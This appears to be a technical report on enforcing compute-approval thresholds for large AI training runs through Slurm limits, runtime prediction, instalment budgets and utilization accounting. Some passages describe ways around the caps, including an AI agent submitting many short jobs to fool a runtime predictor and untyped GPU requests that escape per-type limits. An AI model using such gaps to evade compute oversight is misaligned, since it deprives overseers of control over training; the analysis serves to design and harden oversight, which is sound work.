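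The limit has no effect until an administrator turns on enforcement, and ordinary enforcement is poorly suited to an approval rule. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* explains that, with enforcement on, Slurm will start a job whose usage is still below the limit and kill it when it reaches the limit. The example job would start immediately, without approval, and run for 5.7 days before Slurm killed it. By then it would have saved checkpoints and, at 40% utilization, performed 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

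With the "safe" option, Slurm instead starts a job only if the job can run to the end of its time limit without exceeding the cap. Once the job is running, Slurm never kills it for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*. Safe mode is the right setting for an approval rule because it leaves no partly trained model before somebody has agreed to the run. But if the approvers change their minds during the run, someone has to cancel the job.

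Some clusters, such as the British academic cluster Sulis, instead let a job start whenever its account has any budget left, and run to completion even if it overspends. Sulis' *Account budgets* warns that this can lead to large negative budgets. This policy is reasonable for a university that can settle the debt later, but it would be useless as an approval rule, because a user with one GPU-hour left could start the example job.

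In safe mode, a job over the limit waits in the queue, where it can look like any other job waiting for free chips unless the user looks up the reason. The DenyOnLimit setting rejects it at submission instead. Administrators apply this setting through a quality of service (QOS), a named set of priorities and limits that a job can run under. SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* says DenyOnLimit rejects only jobs that break a limit on their own. A job that is over the limit only because of the user's other jobs still waits.

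A cap entered in the wrong setting may not limit jobs as intended. Begou (2025), in *Setting QoS with slurm 24.05.7*, wanted to limit jobs on a small cluster to 240 processor cores for 12 hours, or 172,800 core-minutes, but entered that figure in a setting that limits the number of cores. Slurm accepted it, and a test job then got 400 cores for 24 hours, more than three times the intended maximum. Another user on the mailing list suggested using MaxTRESMinsPerJob instead. A laboratory should test its cap by submitting a job that the cap should block.

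### Limits that count several jobs

Begou then noticed that one user could run two jobs at once, each just within the limit. Slurm has two kinds of limit that add jobs together. GrpTRESRunMins adds up the time that all running jobs in a group have still to run, judged by their time limits. GrpTRESMins adds up what the group has used in the past as well. (There is also a version of the first limit for each user, which solved Begou's problem.)

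The difference matters for a chain of jobs. The table applies each limit to the example run, split into fourteen one-day jobs on 2,048 H100s. Each job requests 49,152 GPU-hours and starts when the previous one ends. Each limit is set to the strict cap of 281,000 GPU-hours and enforced in safe mode.

| Limit | What it adds up | Result for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| MaxTRESMinsPerJob | One job | All fourteen start |
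| GrpTRESRunMins | Time left on jobs running at the same moment | All fourteen start |
| GrpTRESMins, with Slurm's usual decay | Past and present use, with older use fading | The eighth waits about 17 hours, then starts |
| GrpTRESMins, without decay | All past and present use | The sixth does not start until someone raises the limit or resets the usage |

Slurm's GrpTRESRunMins limit counts running jobs but not finished ones. It works well for its intended purpose, which is to stop one group from filling a cluster. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* gives the example of a limit of 120 GPU-hours, which allows one five-day job or thirty four-hour jobs at once (on one GPU each). Under *Scheduling policy and limits* at NSC, a Swedish supercomputing centre, a project can have at most its monthly allocation of GPU-hours scheduled at the same time. Used for approval,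 GrpTRESRunMins would only catch a user who starts many jobs together.

GrpTRESMins is closest to the ledger described above, but it counts GPU-hours, so low utilization doesn't reduce a job's total. By the time it stops the sixth job, the first five have performed 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization. A ledger that replaced each job's ceiling with its measured compute would have allowed twelve jobs. At the loose cap of 702,000 GPU-hours, GrpTRESMins would allow all fourteen jobs and stop a fifteenth.

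### Usage that fades with time

The third row of the table describes Slurm's default behavior, so an administrator can end up with it unintentionally. Slurm uses the same record of past usage to set job priority, and for that purpose it makes sense to discount older usage. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives a default half-life of seven days, so only half of a user's GPU-hours still count after one week, and a quarter after two.

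A group that uses chips continuously therefore reaches a plateau, at which old usage fades as fast as new usage arrives. The height of the plateau is

daily use × half-life ÷ ln 2 = 49,152 × 7 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 496,000 GPU-hours

for 2,048 H100s. This is below the loose cap. A team could keep all 2,048 chips busy for years under a limit of 702,000 GPU-hours and never reach it. The strict cap does better but still has a gap: about 1,150 H100s could run without a break and stay below 281,000. In a year, at 40% utilization, they would perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

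In *Announcing slurm-quota*, Palancher cites this decay as a reason for writing a separate tool to enforce GPU quotas. Bjørn-Helge Mevik of the University of Oslo replied that Slurm can enforce them, with restrictions. Turning off decay across the whole cluster also changes how Slurm ranks jobs in the queue. A neater solution is a QOS with the NoDecay flag, whose usage record never decays or resets by itself.

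Approvers can also use such a QOS to grant a fixed amount of GPU time. If they approve the example job, an administrator can create a QOS with NoDecay and a GrpTRESMins limit of 41.3 million GPU-minutes, and give the user access to it. The user can use that amount once, in one job or fourteen. Access to a QOS without a limit would be easier to set up, but it would also cover every later job until somebody removed it.

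A single administrator can raise a Slurm limit with one command, without Slurm checking that anyone else agreed, and SchedMD notes that such changes take effect immediately. If the rule is meant to prevent anyone from starting a large run alone, the laboratory also has to control who can change the cap, for example by accepting changes only from a reviewed configuration file.

Other settings can weaken the cap by accident:

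- Where several limits of the same kind apply to one job, Slurm generally uses the first it finds in a fixed order, which need not be the lowest. A strict cap on a user's account has no effect if the job's QOS sets a looser one. Group limits are an exception, since a tighter limit on the account still holds.
- A QOS can multiply the usage it records by a factor. Some clusters might set this factor to zero for a low-priority queue, so that people can use idle chips for free. Jobs in that queue would then add nothing to the total.
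- Slurm can put a job back in the queue after a hardware failure. Palancher found that it does not run the submission check again when it does so, which leaves a gap in any cap that a laboratory writes as a submission script of its own.

### Chips of different speeds

The amount of arithmetic in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. At 16-bit peak rates, an H100 does 3.17 times as much per hour as an A100. If a laboratory with both chips applied the H100 cap of 281,000 GPU-hours to everything, A100 jobs would need approval starting at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If it used the A100 cap of 890,000, an H100 job could perform up to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP without approval. A cap also allows more compute without approval each time the laboratory buys faster chips, unless the laboratory lowers it.

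The solution is to weight each GPU-hour by the chip's peak rate. Slurm can do this with the billing weights described in SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, and it can limit jobs by the weighted total. An administrator could give each H100 a weight of 989 and each A100 a weight of 312, with no weight for processors or memory. One unit of weight for one minute then represents 6 × 10^13 FLOP at peak rate, so the threshold of 10^24 FLOP becomes 1.67 × 10^10 unit-minutes. The example job would need 4.08 × 10^10. The weighted total is the same ceiling that the scheduler could calculate from the peak rate, in different units.

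A cluster's existing GPU weights are unlikely to suit a compute cap, because administrators choose them to share out chips fairly. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* counts an A100 as four of the older P100s, although an A100 does about 30 times as many 16-bit calculations in the same time. A cap based on those weights would underestimate the compute of a 16-bit job on A100s by a factor of about 7.5 compared with one on P100s.

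Separate weights are also easy to get wrong. In a post to Slurm's mailing list, Massimo (2025) described trying to give H100s a weight of 20 and the slower L40S chips a weight of 10. Slurm rejected the configuration, probably because it had an equals sign where Slurm expects a colon. Slurm accepted a single weight of 20 for all GPUs, but that treats the two chips as equal.

A more serious problem arises when a user doesn't specify which type of GPU the job needs. Slurm lets users request a particular type or simply request GPUs. If the administrator has set a limit for one type and the user makes a general request, Slurm does not enforce the limit, even if it assigns GPUs of that type. SchedMD documents this as a design limitation. In a laboratory that capped only "H100" minutes, a user or an agent could leave the type out of the request and receive 2,048 H100s without the cap applying. The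 usage records may also be wrong, because if Slurm tracks only named types, it can record a general request under a type that the job did not receive.

SchedMD's remedy is a short script that rejects any GPU request that doesn't specify a type. A laboratory could also put each kind of chip in its own partition (a separate group of machines with its own queue) and give every GPU in that partition the same weight. The weight would then depend on where the job runs, regardless of what the user typed.

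## How far can the requested accelerators and running time be trusted?

A cap on GPU-hours relies on the number of accelerators and the time limit in the request. Both are reliable maximums if the scheduler gives the job no more chips than it requested and stops it at the time limit. Neither is a good prediction of what the job will use. Jobs lose chips to hardware faults, leave them idle while starting up, and often finish long before their time limit. People also stop many of the largest training runs by hand, at a point nobody chose in advance.

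### Requested, allocated, held and working accelerators

Four different numbers can describe how many accelerators a job has. The table gives them for the example job while it waits for a replacement for one failed eight-GPU node.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example job | Can the scheduler see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The number in the submission | 2,048 | Yes, at submission |
| Allocated | The number the scheduler assigned at the start | 2,048 | Yes, when the job starts |
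| Held | The number still reserved for the job | 2,040 | Yes, once it has removed the failed node |
| Working | The number carrying out training at this moment | 0 | No, this takes measurements from the chips or the program |

In most training jobs, the scheduler allocates exactly as many accelerators as the user requested. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied Helios, a datacenter of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*. They explain that a training job needs all its GPUs at once, so the scheduler assigns all of them or none. In Helios, the job then keeps them until it ends or the user stops it.

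Elastic jobs are an exception because they can gain or lose accelerators while they run. *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two research schedulers for such jobs. Optimus changes the number of GPUs to finish jobs sooner, and Pollux adjusts a job's resources according to how much useful training progress those resources produce.

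An approval check that uses only the starting number of accelerators would miss most of an elastic job's compute. Suppose a user requests 512 H100s for 14 days. The ceiling is 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, below the 10^24 threshold, so the job starts without approval. If it grows to 2,048 H100s after the first day, the ceiling rises to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The scheduler should therefore calculate the ceiling from the maximum number of accelerators the job may use, or repeat the check before adding more. It can do either without the user's help because it assigns every chip the job uses.

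Hardware faults reduce the number of chips a job can use. On the 800-GPU SAKURAONE cluster, Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults between January and March 2025, nine of them in GPUs. Restarting the node fixed ten, but three needed replacement parts that took days or weeks to arrive. Thirteen faults came in January, the first month of full operation, and three in March. If faults rise in proportion to the number of nodes, the example job would have about 15 faults in its two weeks at the January rate and three or four at the March rate.

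Some users request spare nodes as replacements in case others fail. If the example's user requested 2,080 GPUs to keep 2,048 training, the scheduler would count 1.6% more GPU-hours than the training used. That error is small, but the example job is only 2% below the threshold at 40% utilization. A laboratory can avoid the error by keeping spares in a pool outside the jobs, which also lets several runs share them.

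### Chips that wait for the job to start

A job can hold all its chips for several minutes before any training begins. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *BootSeer*, measured this delay for more than 28,000 jobs submitted in one week to a cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and some took 15 minutes or more. Part of that time is spent in the queue, where a job holds no GPUs. The remaining stages typically took:

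- 20 to 40 seconds to load the container image, a package with the program and most of the software it needs
- 100 to 300 seconds to install further software and check the machines
- 100 to 200 seconds to set up the model and load a checkpoint

Large jobs start more slowly because every server has to wait for the slowest one. In one job on 11,520 GPUs, most of the 1,440 servers installed their software within 60 seconds, but fewer than 1% took up to 92 seconds, and the others stood idle until those finished.

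A single start hardly affects a job's total. Seven idle minutes on 2,048 GPUs use 239 GPU-hours, or 0.03% of what the example job requests. Repeated restarts waste more. Li and colleagues describe a job on 4,864 GPUs that went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At the typical times for the three stages, those start-ups would have taken between 1.6 and 3.9 hours, or 8% to 19% of the period. Most large jobs in their data started two to eight times.

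The scheduler's records include this idle time because they show which chips a job holds, not whether the chips are working. Whether a compute estimate needs correcting for it depends on how the laboratory measures utilization. A figure of 40% averaged over the full length of earlier jobs already accounts for slow starts. If the laboratory measured utilization only during steady training, it should subtract the idle time from the running time before estimating compute.

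Once training is under way, the chips in large jobs are rarely idle. Konishi and colleagues report that median GPU utilization on SAKURAONE was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes and 23.4% for single-node jobs. They measure the share of time a GPU was busy, which differs from utilization as this comparison of checks defines it, because a busy chip can still run far below its peak rate. Still, the figures suggest that for a job large enough to need approval, the GPU-hours allocated are a fair guide to the hours its GPUs are busy.

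### Why users ask for too much time

The requested time limit is much less accurate than the requested number of chips. Researchers have studied time limits since the 1990s because supercomputer schedulers use them for backfilling. When a large job is waiting for enough processors, the scheduler can run a smaller job first if it will finish before the large one could start. This depends on how long each job will run, so users submit an estimate, and the scheduler kills jobs that exceed it.

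Designers of these systems assumed that users would estimate carefully, because a shorter estimate helps a job start earlier, but the system kills a job that runs past its estimate. In *Utilization, predictability, workloads, and user runtime estimates in scheduling the IBM SP2* (2001), Mu'alem and Feitelson tested this assumption on records of about 175,000 jobs from three supercomputers, two in the United States and one in Sweden. For each job, they calculated the share of the requested time that it used.

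Users' requested times were good upper limits on running time but poor predictions of it. Jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally were about equally likely to use any share of their requested time, so a job that requested ten hours was about as likely to run for one hour as for nine. A noticeable group of jobs used 100% of their requested time, but on each machine at least 94% of that group had been killed for reaching the limit. Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that users fear losing a job more than they value an early start.

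In *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007) add that users like round numbers, so 90% of jobs have one of the same 20 runtime estimates. They also cite evidence that users are confident in their estimates and probably couldn't give much better ones if asked.

If a job is equally likely to use any share of the time it requests, the average job uses half, and a cap based on requested GPU-hours overstates actual use by about a factor of two. The example job would then have a 59% chance of running longer than 5.7 days, when it could cross the threshold at perfect efficiency. At a more realistic 45% utilization, it would have to run for 12.7 days to cross, and the chance of that is about 9%, but the strict cap would send it to the approvers every time.

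These numbers come from old machines with short jobs. The four records that Tsafrir and colleagues used run from 1996 to 2003, and their average job length ranged from one to just over three hours. Someone who requests two weeks on 2,048 H100s has probably thought harder about the limit than someone who requests two hours on a few processors. But the motive for padding the request is at least as strong, because a job killed on the fourteenth day can lose much more work than one killed after two hours.

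A laboratory should still use the padded limit for the approval decision. The 9% chance describes an average user, but an approval rule also has to work against someone who intends to use every hour. The limit caps that person's usage too, unlike a statistic about other people's jobs. The padding also matters little once the job ends, because a ledger can then release the unused part of the reservation.

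An approval rule would probably reduce padding by itself, because a user who can avoid approval by requesting five days instead of 14 has a good reason to work out how long the job needs. But the same user might also request five days for a 14-day run and resume it in a new job, which only a total across jobs would catch. In the Swedish records, 793 of the jobs killed at their limit had requested exactly four hours, the daytime maximum. Mu'alem and Feitelson suspect that some of them were long programs split in the same way, with each job saving its state for the next to resume.

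Jobs do not always stop exactly at the limit. Tsafrir and colleagues found jobs that ran past their estimates, usually by a minute or less, which is probably the time it takes to kill a job. An extra minute on the example's chips adds at most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, far too little to matter. A few jobs ran over by much more, for reasons nobody could establish. A laboratory should therefore set an alarm for jobs that run past their limit, and treat any extension of a running job's limit as a new request.

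### Predicting the running time from past jobs

A scheduler could also predict the running time from past jobs, because users tend to run the same programs many times. Published predictors differ in which past jobs they use and in how they handle a job that doesn't resemble any earlier one.

| Predictor | Which past jobs it uses | Prediction for an unfamiliar job |
|---|---|---|
| Mu'alem and Feitelson | Same user, program and number of nodes, within the last week | A cautious figure from all jobs on the machine |
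| Tsafrir and colleagues | The user's last two finished jobs | The user's own estimate |
| Hu and colleagues, for Helios | The user's jobs with similar names, plus a model trained on all jobs | Partly the average of jobs with the same number of GPUs |
| Luo and colleagues | Jobs from the same user and recurring group | Zero training steps |

Mu'alem and Feitelson predicted each job's running time from the average for similar past jobs, adding one and a half standard deviations so that the prediction would seldom be too short. In a test on 62,630 jobs from one of the American machines, the prediction was still too short for 19%, and about half of those had similar past jobs to predict from. A scheduler that killed jobs at the predicted time would have ended all of the underpredicted jobs too early, so they judged the method unworkable for backfilling.

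Tsafrir and colleagues kept the user's estimate as the time at which the scheduler kills a job, but used a separate prediction for planning. They measure accuracy as the smaller of the predicted and actual times divided by the larger, so predicting 14 days for a seven-day job scores 50%. Using the average running time of the user's last two jobs as the prediction was up to twice as accurate as the users' own estimates. If a job runs longer than predicted, the scheduler goes back to the user's estimate.

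Similarly, approvers can use the time limit to decide whether a job needs consent, and use a prediction for everything else, such as estimating when a run will finish or how much of the ledger's reserved compute will be freed.

The predictor for Helios uses more information. The study covers 3.36 million jobs that ran on 6,416 GPUs over six months in 2020. The predictor combines two estimates of a new job's running time, then multiplies the result by the number of GPUs to get its GPU time. One estimate is the average running time of the user's past jobs with similar names, weighted toward recent ones. The other comes from a machine learning model that also considers details such as the time of submission. Compared with running jobs in order of arrival, starting with those that had the lowest predicted GPU time cut the average time from submission to completion by a factor of 1.5 to 6.5 in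 simulations.

Luo and colleagues predict the number of training steps from a record of about 758,000 jobs on a cluster with 6,000 GPUs. Nearly 65% of those jobs had been submitted at least five times in two months. The predictor groups jobs that share a user, dataset and command, then uses the group and the user to predict the next job's length. It was right for about 60% of jobs. In a small test on real hardware, their scheduler's total completion time was 7% longer than with perfect knowledge of every job's length.

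That result is better evidence of good scheduling than of accurate prediction. A scheduler that wants to run short jobs first only has to put them in roughly the right order, so mistaking a six-day job for a nine-day one does little harm. Hu and colleagues found the same when they simulated Philly, an older Microsoft cluster whose records lack job names. They gave each job's estimated running time a random error similar to those in Helios, and the average completion time was only 9% longer than under a comparable scheduler that knew every running time. An approval check compares one job with a fixed threshold, so an error of that size can change whether the job needs approval.

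### Can a predictor handle a rare, very large run?

Methods that learn from recurring jobs work worst on the jobs that an approval rule covers. A laboratory may start only a few runs above its threshold each year, and each will probably have a new model, a new dataset or more chips than the last. Mu'alem and Feitelson's predictor uses only a week of job history, so it could use one 14-day run to predict the next only if the second began within a week of the first one's end.

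Short tests before a large run make this problem worse. Suppose the example's user first runs the program for two minutes to see whether it starts, then for 30 minutes to check its speed. A predictor that averages the user's last two jobs will predict that the full run will last 16 minutes. On 2,048 H100s, that is 546 GPU-hours, or at most 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/500 of the threshold. Repeated restarts have the same effect, because each one can add another short job to the user's history.

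The fallbacks for unfamiliar jobs are no better. An average over jobs with the same number of GPUs mixes full runs with crashed starts and brief tests. Helios also has few jobs as large as the example to average, since its largest request was for 2,048 GPUs. Luo and colleagues predict zero steps for a new kind of job, which makes sense for their purpose of moving it through the queue quickly. In an approval system, the same prediction would put every run that was the first of its kind below the threshold.

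This weakness doesn't show up in overall accuracy figures, because they weight every job equally. In each Helios cluster, more than half of the GPU jobs used a single GPU, but together these jobs took only 3% to 12% of the GPU time. A predictor could therefore be right about 60% of jobs and still be wrong about every job large enough to need approval.

Users can manipulate a predictor that learns from job names or recent jobs. An AI agent with access to the cluster could submit a few dozen one-minute jobs under the name it plans to use for a long run, so that the predictor expects the long run to be short too. But understating the time limit wouldn't help the agent, because the scheduler ends the job when the stated time is up.

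Another approach predicts when a run will end from its progress so far. Training usually aims to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. As Hu and colleagues summarize it, Optimus uses this progress during training to estimate when the model will converge, the point after which further steps help little.

A simplified example shows how such a fit works and how sensitive it is. Suppose the loss after k steps follows the curve

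loss = 2 + a / k

and the scheduler estimates from the first part of the run that a is 2,000. If the user wants to stop once another 10,000 steps would lower the loss by less than 0.001, the run will end after about 137,000 steps. If a is really 2,400, it will end after 150,000, so an error of 20% in the fit moves the end by about 10%. But if the user decides to continue until the gain falls below 0.0005, the run will last 195,000 steps, or 43% longer than first predicted. The user's idea of "good enough" matters more here than the quality of the fit.

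This approach does not depend on recurring jobs, so it suits rare runs better. It cannot help at submission, because the curve has no points until the run starts. During the run, approvers can use it to see when the model is likely to need more compute than its user expected.

### Runs without a fixed end

For many large runs, the user doesn't know the length either. Konishi and colleagues report that the best number of training steps is often hard to determine in advance, so users of the SAKURAONE cluster set a generous maximum and cancelled jobs by hand. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the cluster's GPU time. Failed jobs were 16.9% of all jobs but took only 0.3% of the GPU time, since most crashed early.

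Helios shows a similar pattern on a broader range of work. Users cancelled roughly 70% of the jobs on 64 or more GPUs, and fewer than a quarter of those jobs ran to completion. A user might cancel a job because the model was already accurate enough or because they had given up on the experiment, but in both cases they decided to end it while it was running.

In pre-training, the user at least knows the size of the dataset and can state the largest number of tokens the run might process, though this maximum may be well above what the user expects to need. If the example run needs its full 14 days to process 2.3 trillion tokens, a cautious maximum of 4 trillion would require a time limit of about 24 days. The request would then be clearly above the threshold, even though the run would probably stop just below it.

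Reinforcement learning often lacks even that limit. The model generates its own attempts at a task, so the data doesn't run out, and engineers have reason to continue as long as the scores improve. They may also end a run within hours. Li and colleagues describe teams at ByteDance that apply different post-training strategies to the same base model and drop any that don't quickly improve it. The paper also describes engineers restarting runs several times from an earlier checkpoint to find out why the loss suddenly rose.

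When a run's length depends on results that do not exist yet, asking for a better estimate will not help. The user can still say how much compute the run may use before someone reviews it again.

### Approving a budget in instalments

Under an instalment rule, the approvers grant a fixed amount of compute instead of a whole run. When the run has used it, the program saves a checkpoint and stops, unless the approvers have granted more. The user does not have to predict the end, and the approvers never agree to more than the next instalment. (Making the job stop at the right moment is a matter for metering.)

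The main benefit is that each new decision can draw on better evidence. By the second instalment, the laboratory can test the capabilities of a partly trained model.

The size of the instalments determines how often the approvers have to meet. The table compares two schedules for an open-ended run that eventually uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 2,048 H100s about 229 days at 40% utilization.

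| | Equal instalments of 10^24 FLOP | Total allowance doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed | 16 | 5 |
| Length of each instalment | 14 days | 14, 14, 29, 57 and 114 days |
| Largest amount granted at once | 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |

Doubling the allowance at each approval saves the approvers' time, but the longest gaps between reviews then come when the model has had the most training. A laboratory could double the allowance at first and then cap each instalment, for example at one month of computing.

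Stopping a job wastes little GPU time compared with leaving its chips idle. Pausing and resuming one takes seconds to minutes, according to Luo and colleagues, although a very large model can take longer. If the example's 2,048 GPUs wait for a signature from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., they lose 24,576 GPU-hours, or 3.6% of the whole job. The user should therefore request the next instalment before the current one runs out. With an instalment of 10^24 FLOP, a reminder when 80% has been used would give the approvers almost three days to respond.

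Instalments have two weaknesses. Approvers may find it hard to refuse the ninth request after agreeing to eight, because the laboratory has already used months of computing on the model. Stating in the first approval which test results would end the run helps. Users might also call a run open-ended to get a small first instalment through without review, while expecting to go far beyond the threshold. Approval should therefore come before the first instalment if the user's stated maximum exceeds the threshold or the user states no maximum.

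OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, though without a published compute budget. It held back its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The decision to proceed thus depended on results from smaller runs, as it would under instalments, but the stages were separate runs rather than parts of one.

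### Rules that depend on the kind of run

A laboratory can avoid estimating compute by choosing a trigger that doesn't depend on the job's size. OpenAI's monitoring rule for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools applies to models at least as capable as Sol, whether a job runs for an hour on eight chips or a month on thousands. After deciding on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

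Before this change, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every training run with tools. The new system first checks the model's internal activity at every token it generates. It sends suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

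Such a trigger suits automated monitoring better than human approval, because software can watch thousands of small evaluations, far more than approvers could properly review. A laboratory could require human approval only for a narrower set of runs, such as any reinforcement learning with tools on its most capable model that lasts longer than a day. This would catch short runs that greatly improve a strong model, which a compute threshold can miss.

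To apply OpenAI's rule, the scheduler needs to know which model the job starts from, whether the job can use tools, and whether it is training or evaluating. Storage records can identify the starting model. The laboratory can control tool use by giving tools and internet access only to jobs that declare them. The distinction between training and evaluation matters less, because the rule covers both and a user gains nothing by labelling one as the other.

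Judging capability is harder because a model can become more capable during the run. A job might start from a model slightly less capable than Sol and surpass it on the third day. The laboratory could test checkpoints during the run, or set the trigger somewhat below the level that concerns it.

OpenAI also chose what to pause in two cases by the kind of work, which did not require knowing how many FLOP a job would use. When it first warned about Astra's possible cyber capabilities, it paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later explained that some work had resumed under stronger controls while other work remained on hold.

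The largest gap in these rules is pre-training. A new model has no capabilities yet to compare with Sol's, and ordinary pre-training uses no tools, so the example job would not trigger OpenAI's monitoring rule at any size.

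## How much arithmetic does a GPU-hour deliver?

Two jobs that use the same chips for the same number of hours can differ severalfold in how much arithmetic they do. The example job's 688,128 GPU-hours yield about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilization, 9.8 × 10^23 at 40% and 1.2 × 10^24 at 50%. All three rates are plausible, but only 50% puts the job over the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives 20% to 60% as typical for language models.

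### Three percentages with similar names

The utilization in C = N × L × H × U is what engineers call model FLOP utilization, or MFU. The measure goes back to a 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. It starts from the observed speed of training:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (accelerators × peak rate)

Training a dense model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the example's 70-billion-parameter model needs 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. (The PaLM formula, given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), adds a term that grows with the length of the texts.) At its 16-bit peak, an H100 could train this model on 2,355 tokens a second. If each chip processes 942 tokens a second, the MFU is 40%.

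Hardware FLOP utilization, or HFU, has the same denominator but counts every operation the chips perform. The main difference is recomputed activations, which MFU leaves out. If a program recomputes all of them, it performs about eight operations per parameter instead of six, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting. A job with an MFU of 40% would then have an HFU of 53%. Using the HFU in the formula would give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the example job. The job would then go to the approvers because of operations that the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum don't count.

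Monitoring tools display a third percentage, "GPU utilization", which is the share of time a GPU is busy. Its median was 98.4% for large jobs on SAKURAONE. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this percentage can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that is fetching numbers from memory still counts as busy. Using 98.4% as U would put the example job at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about two and a half times the figure at 40%.

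### Losses within a training step

Chips deliver less than their peak rate in training, and some of this shortfall occurs even on a single chip. NVIDIA's peak rate for the H100 assumes that the part of the chip that multiplies matrices runs at 1,830 MHz. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) kept an H100 busy with one large matrix multiplication and found that its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to limit power and heat. At that clock speed, even perfect code would reach only 74% of the peak. Smaller operations between the multiplications lower the figure further because memory speed limits them.

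Chips also lose time communicating with each other. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among several, which have to exchange intermediate results many times in each training step. The chips also have to combine their proposed parameter changes at the end of the step. Programs can overlap much of this communication with computation, but the chips sit idle during the rest.

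Engineers often divide a model into groups of layers and place each group on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The last station has nothing to do until the first pieces of the batch reach it, and the first station waits at the end for results to come back. With p stations and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share is about

(p − 1) ÷ (p + m − 1)

With 8 stations, the chips are idle 18% of the time when there are 32 pieces and 47% when there are only 8 pieces. Using more pieces reduces idle time, but the chips' memory limits how many a program can use.

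That formula assumes that all stations work at the same speed, but in practice some are slower and the others wait for them. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured the resulting delay in 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran on at least 128 GPUs each at ByteDance between January and May 2024. They used records of when each operation started and ended to simulate how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed, then compared the result with the actual time.

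Slow workers wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours in the study. They made 42.5% of jobs at least 10% slower, and about 1% of jobs lost 45% or more of their GPU-hours. Broken machines caused most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the affected jobs, although those jobs took three times as long as they should have. More often, the last pipeline stage had too much work, or some parts of the batch contained longer texts than others. The computation for attention, which relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of a text's length, so attention can take 32 times as long for one text of 32,000 tokens as for 32 texts of 1,000.

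Losses this large can determine whether the example job needs approval. If the job would reach 45% utilization without slow workers, a 10% slowdown lowers that to 40.9%, almost exactly the break-even point, and the study's average slowdown of 28% lowers it to 35%.

### Losses between steps

Start-up, saving checkpoints and recovering from failures all fall between steps, so an MFU figure from steady training leaves them out. Over a whole job, therefore,

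U = MFU during steps × share of time spent on steps

Reflection, an American AI company, published both numbers for its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and that the job had to recover 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. The GPUs then took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of their normal speed, so a typical restart took roughly an hour. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it had finished speeding up.

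MFU was 21% in steady training and 18% averaged over all steps, including the slow ones after restarts. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days, or about 83% if we exclude the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, which is two-thirds of the steady figure. The model's size provides a rough check. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so if this run covered all 23.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, it required 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of what the chips could have done at their peak rate.

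Other large runs lost less. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days but more than 90% effective training time. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced that run's MFU by only 1%, though Meta's figure is consistent with a larger loss. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. By contrast, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that took about 57 days when it should have taken about 25 at its MFU.

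Failure rates also differ between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or about 42 in two weeks. The SAKURAONE record suggested between three and 15 faults in the same time for the example job, which uses twice as many GPUs. If the example job reached 40% utilization during training steps but spent only 90% of its time on them, its overall utilization would be 36% and its total compute 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

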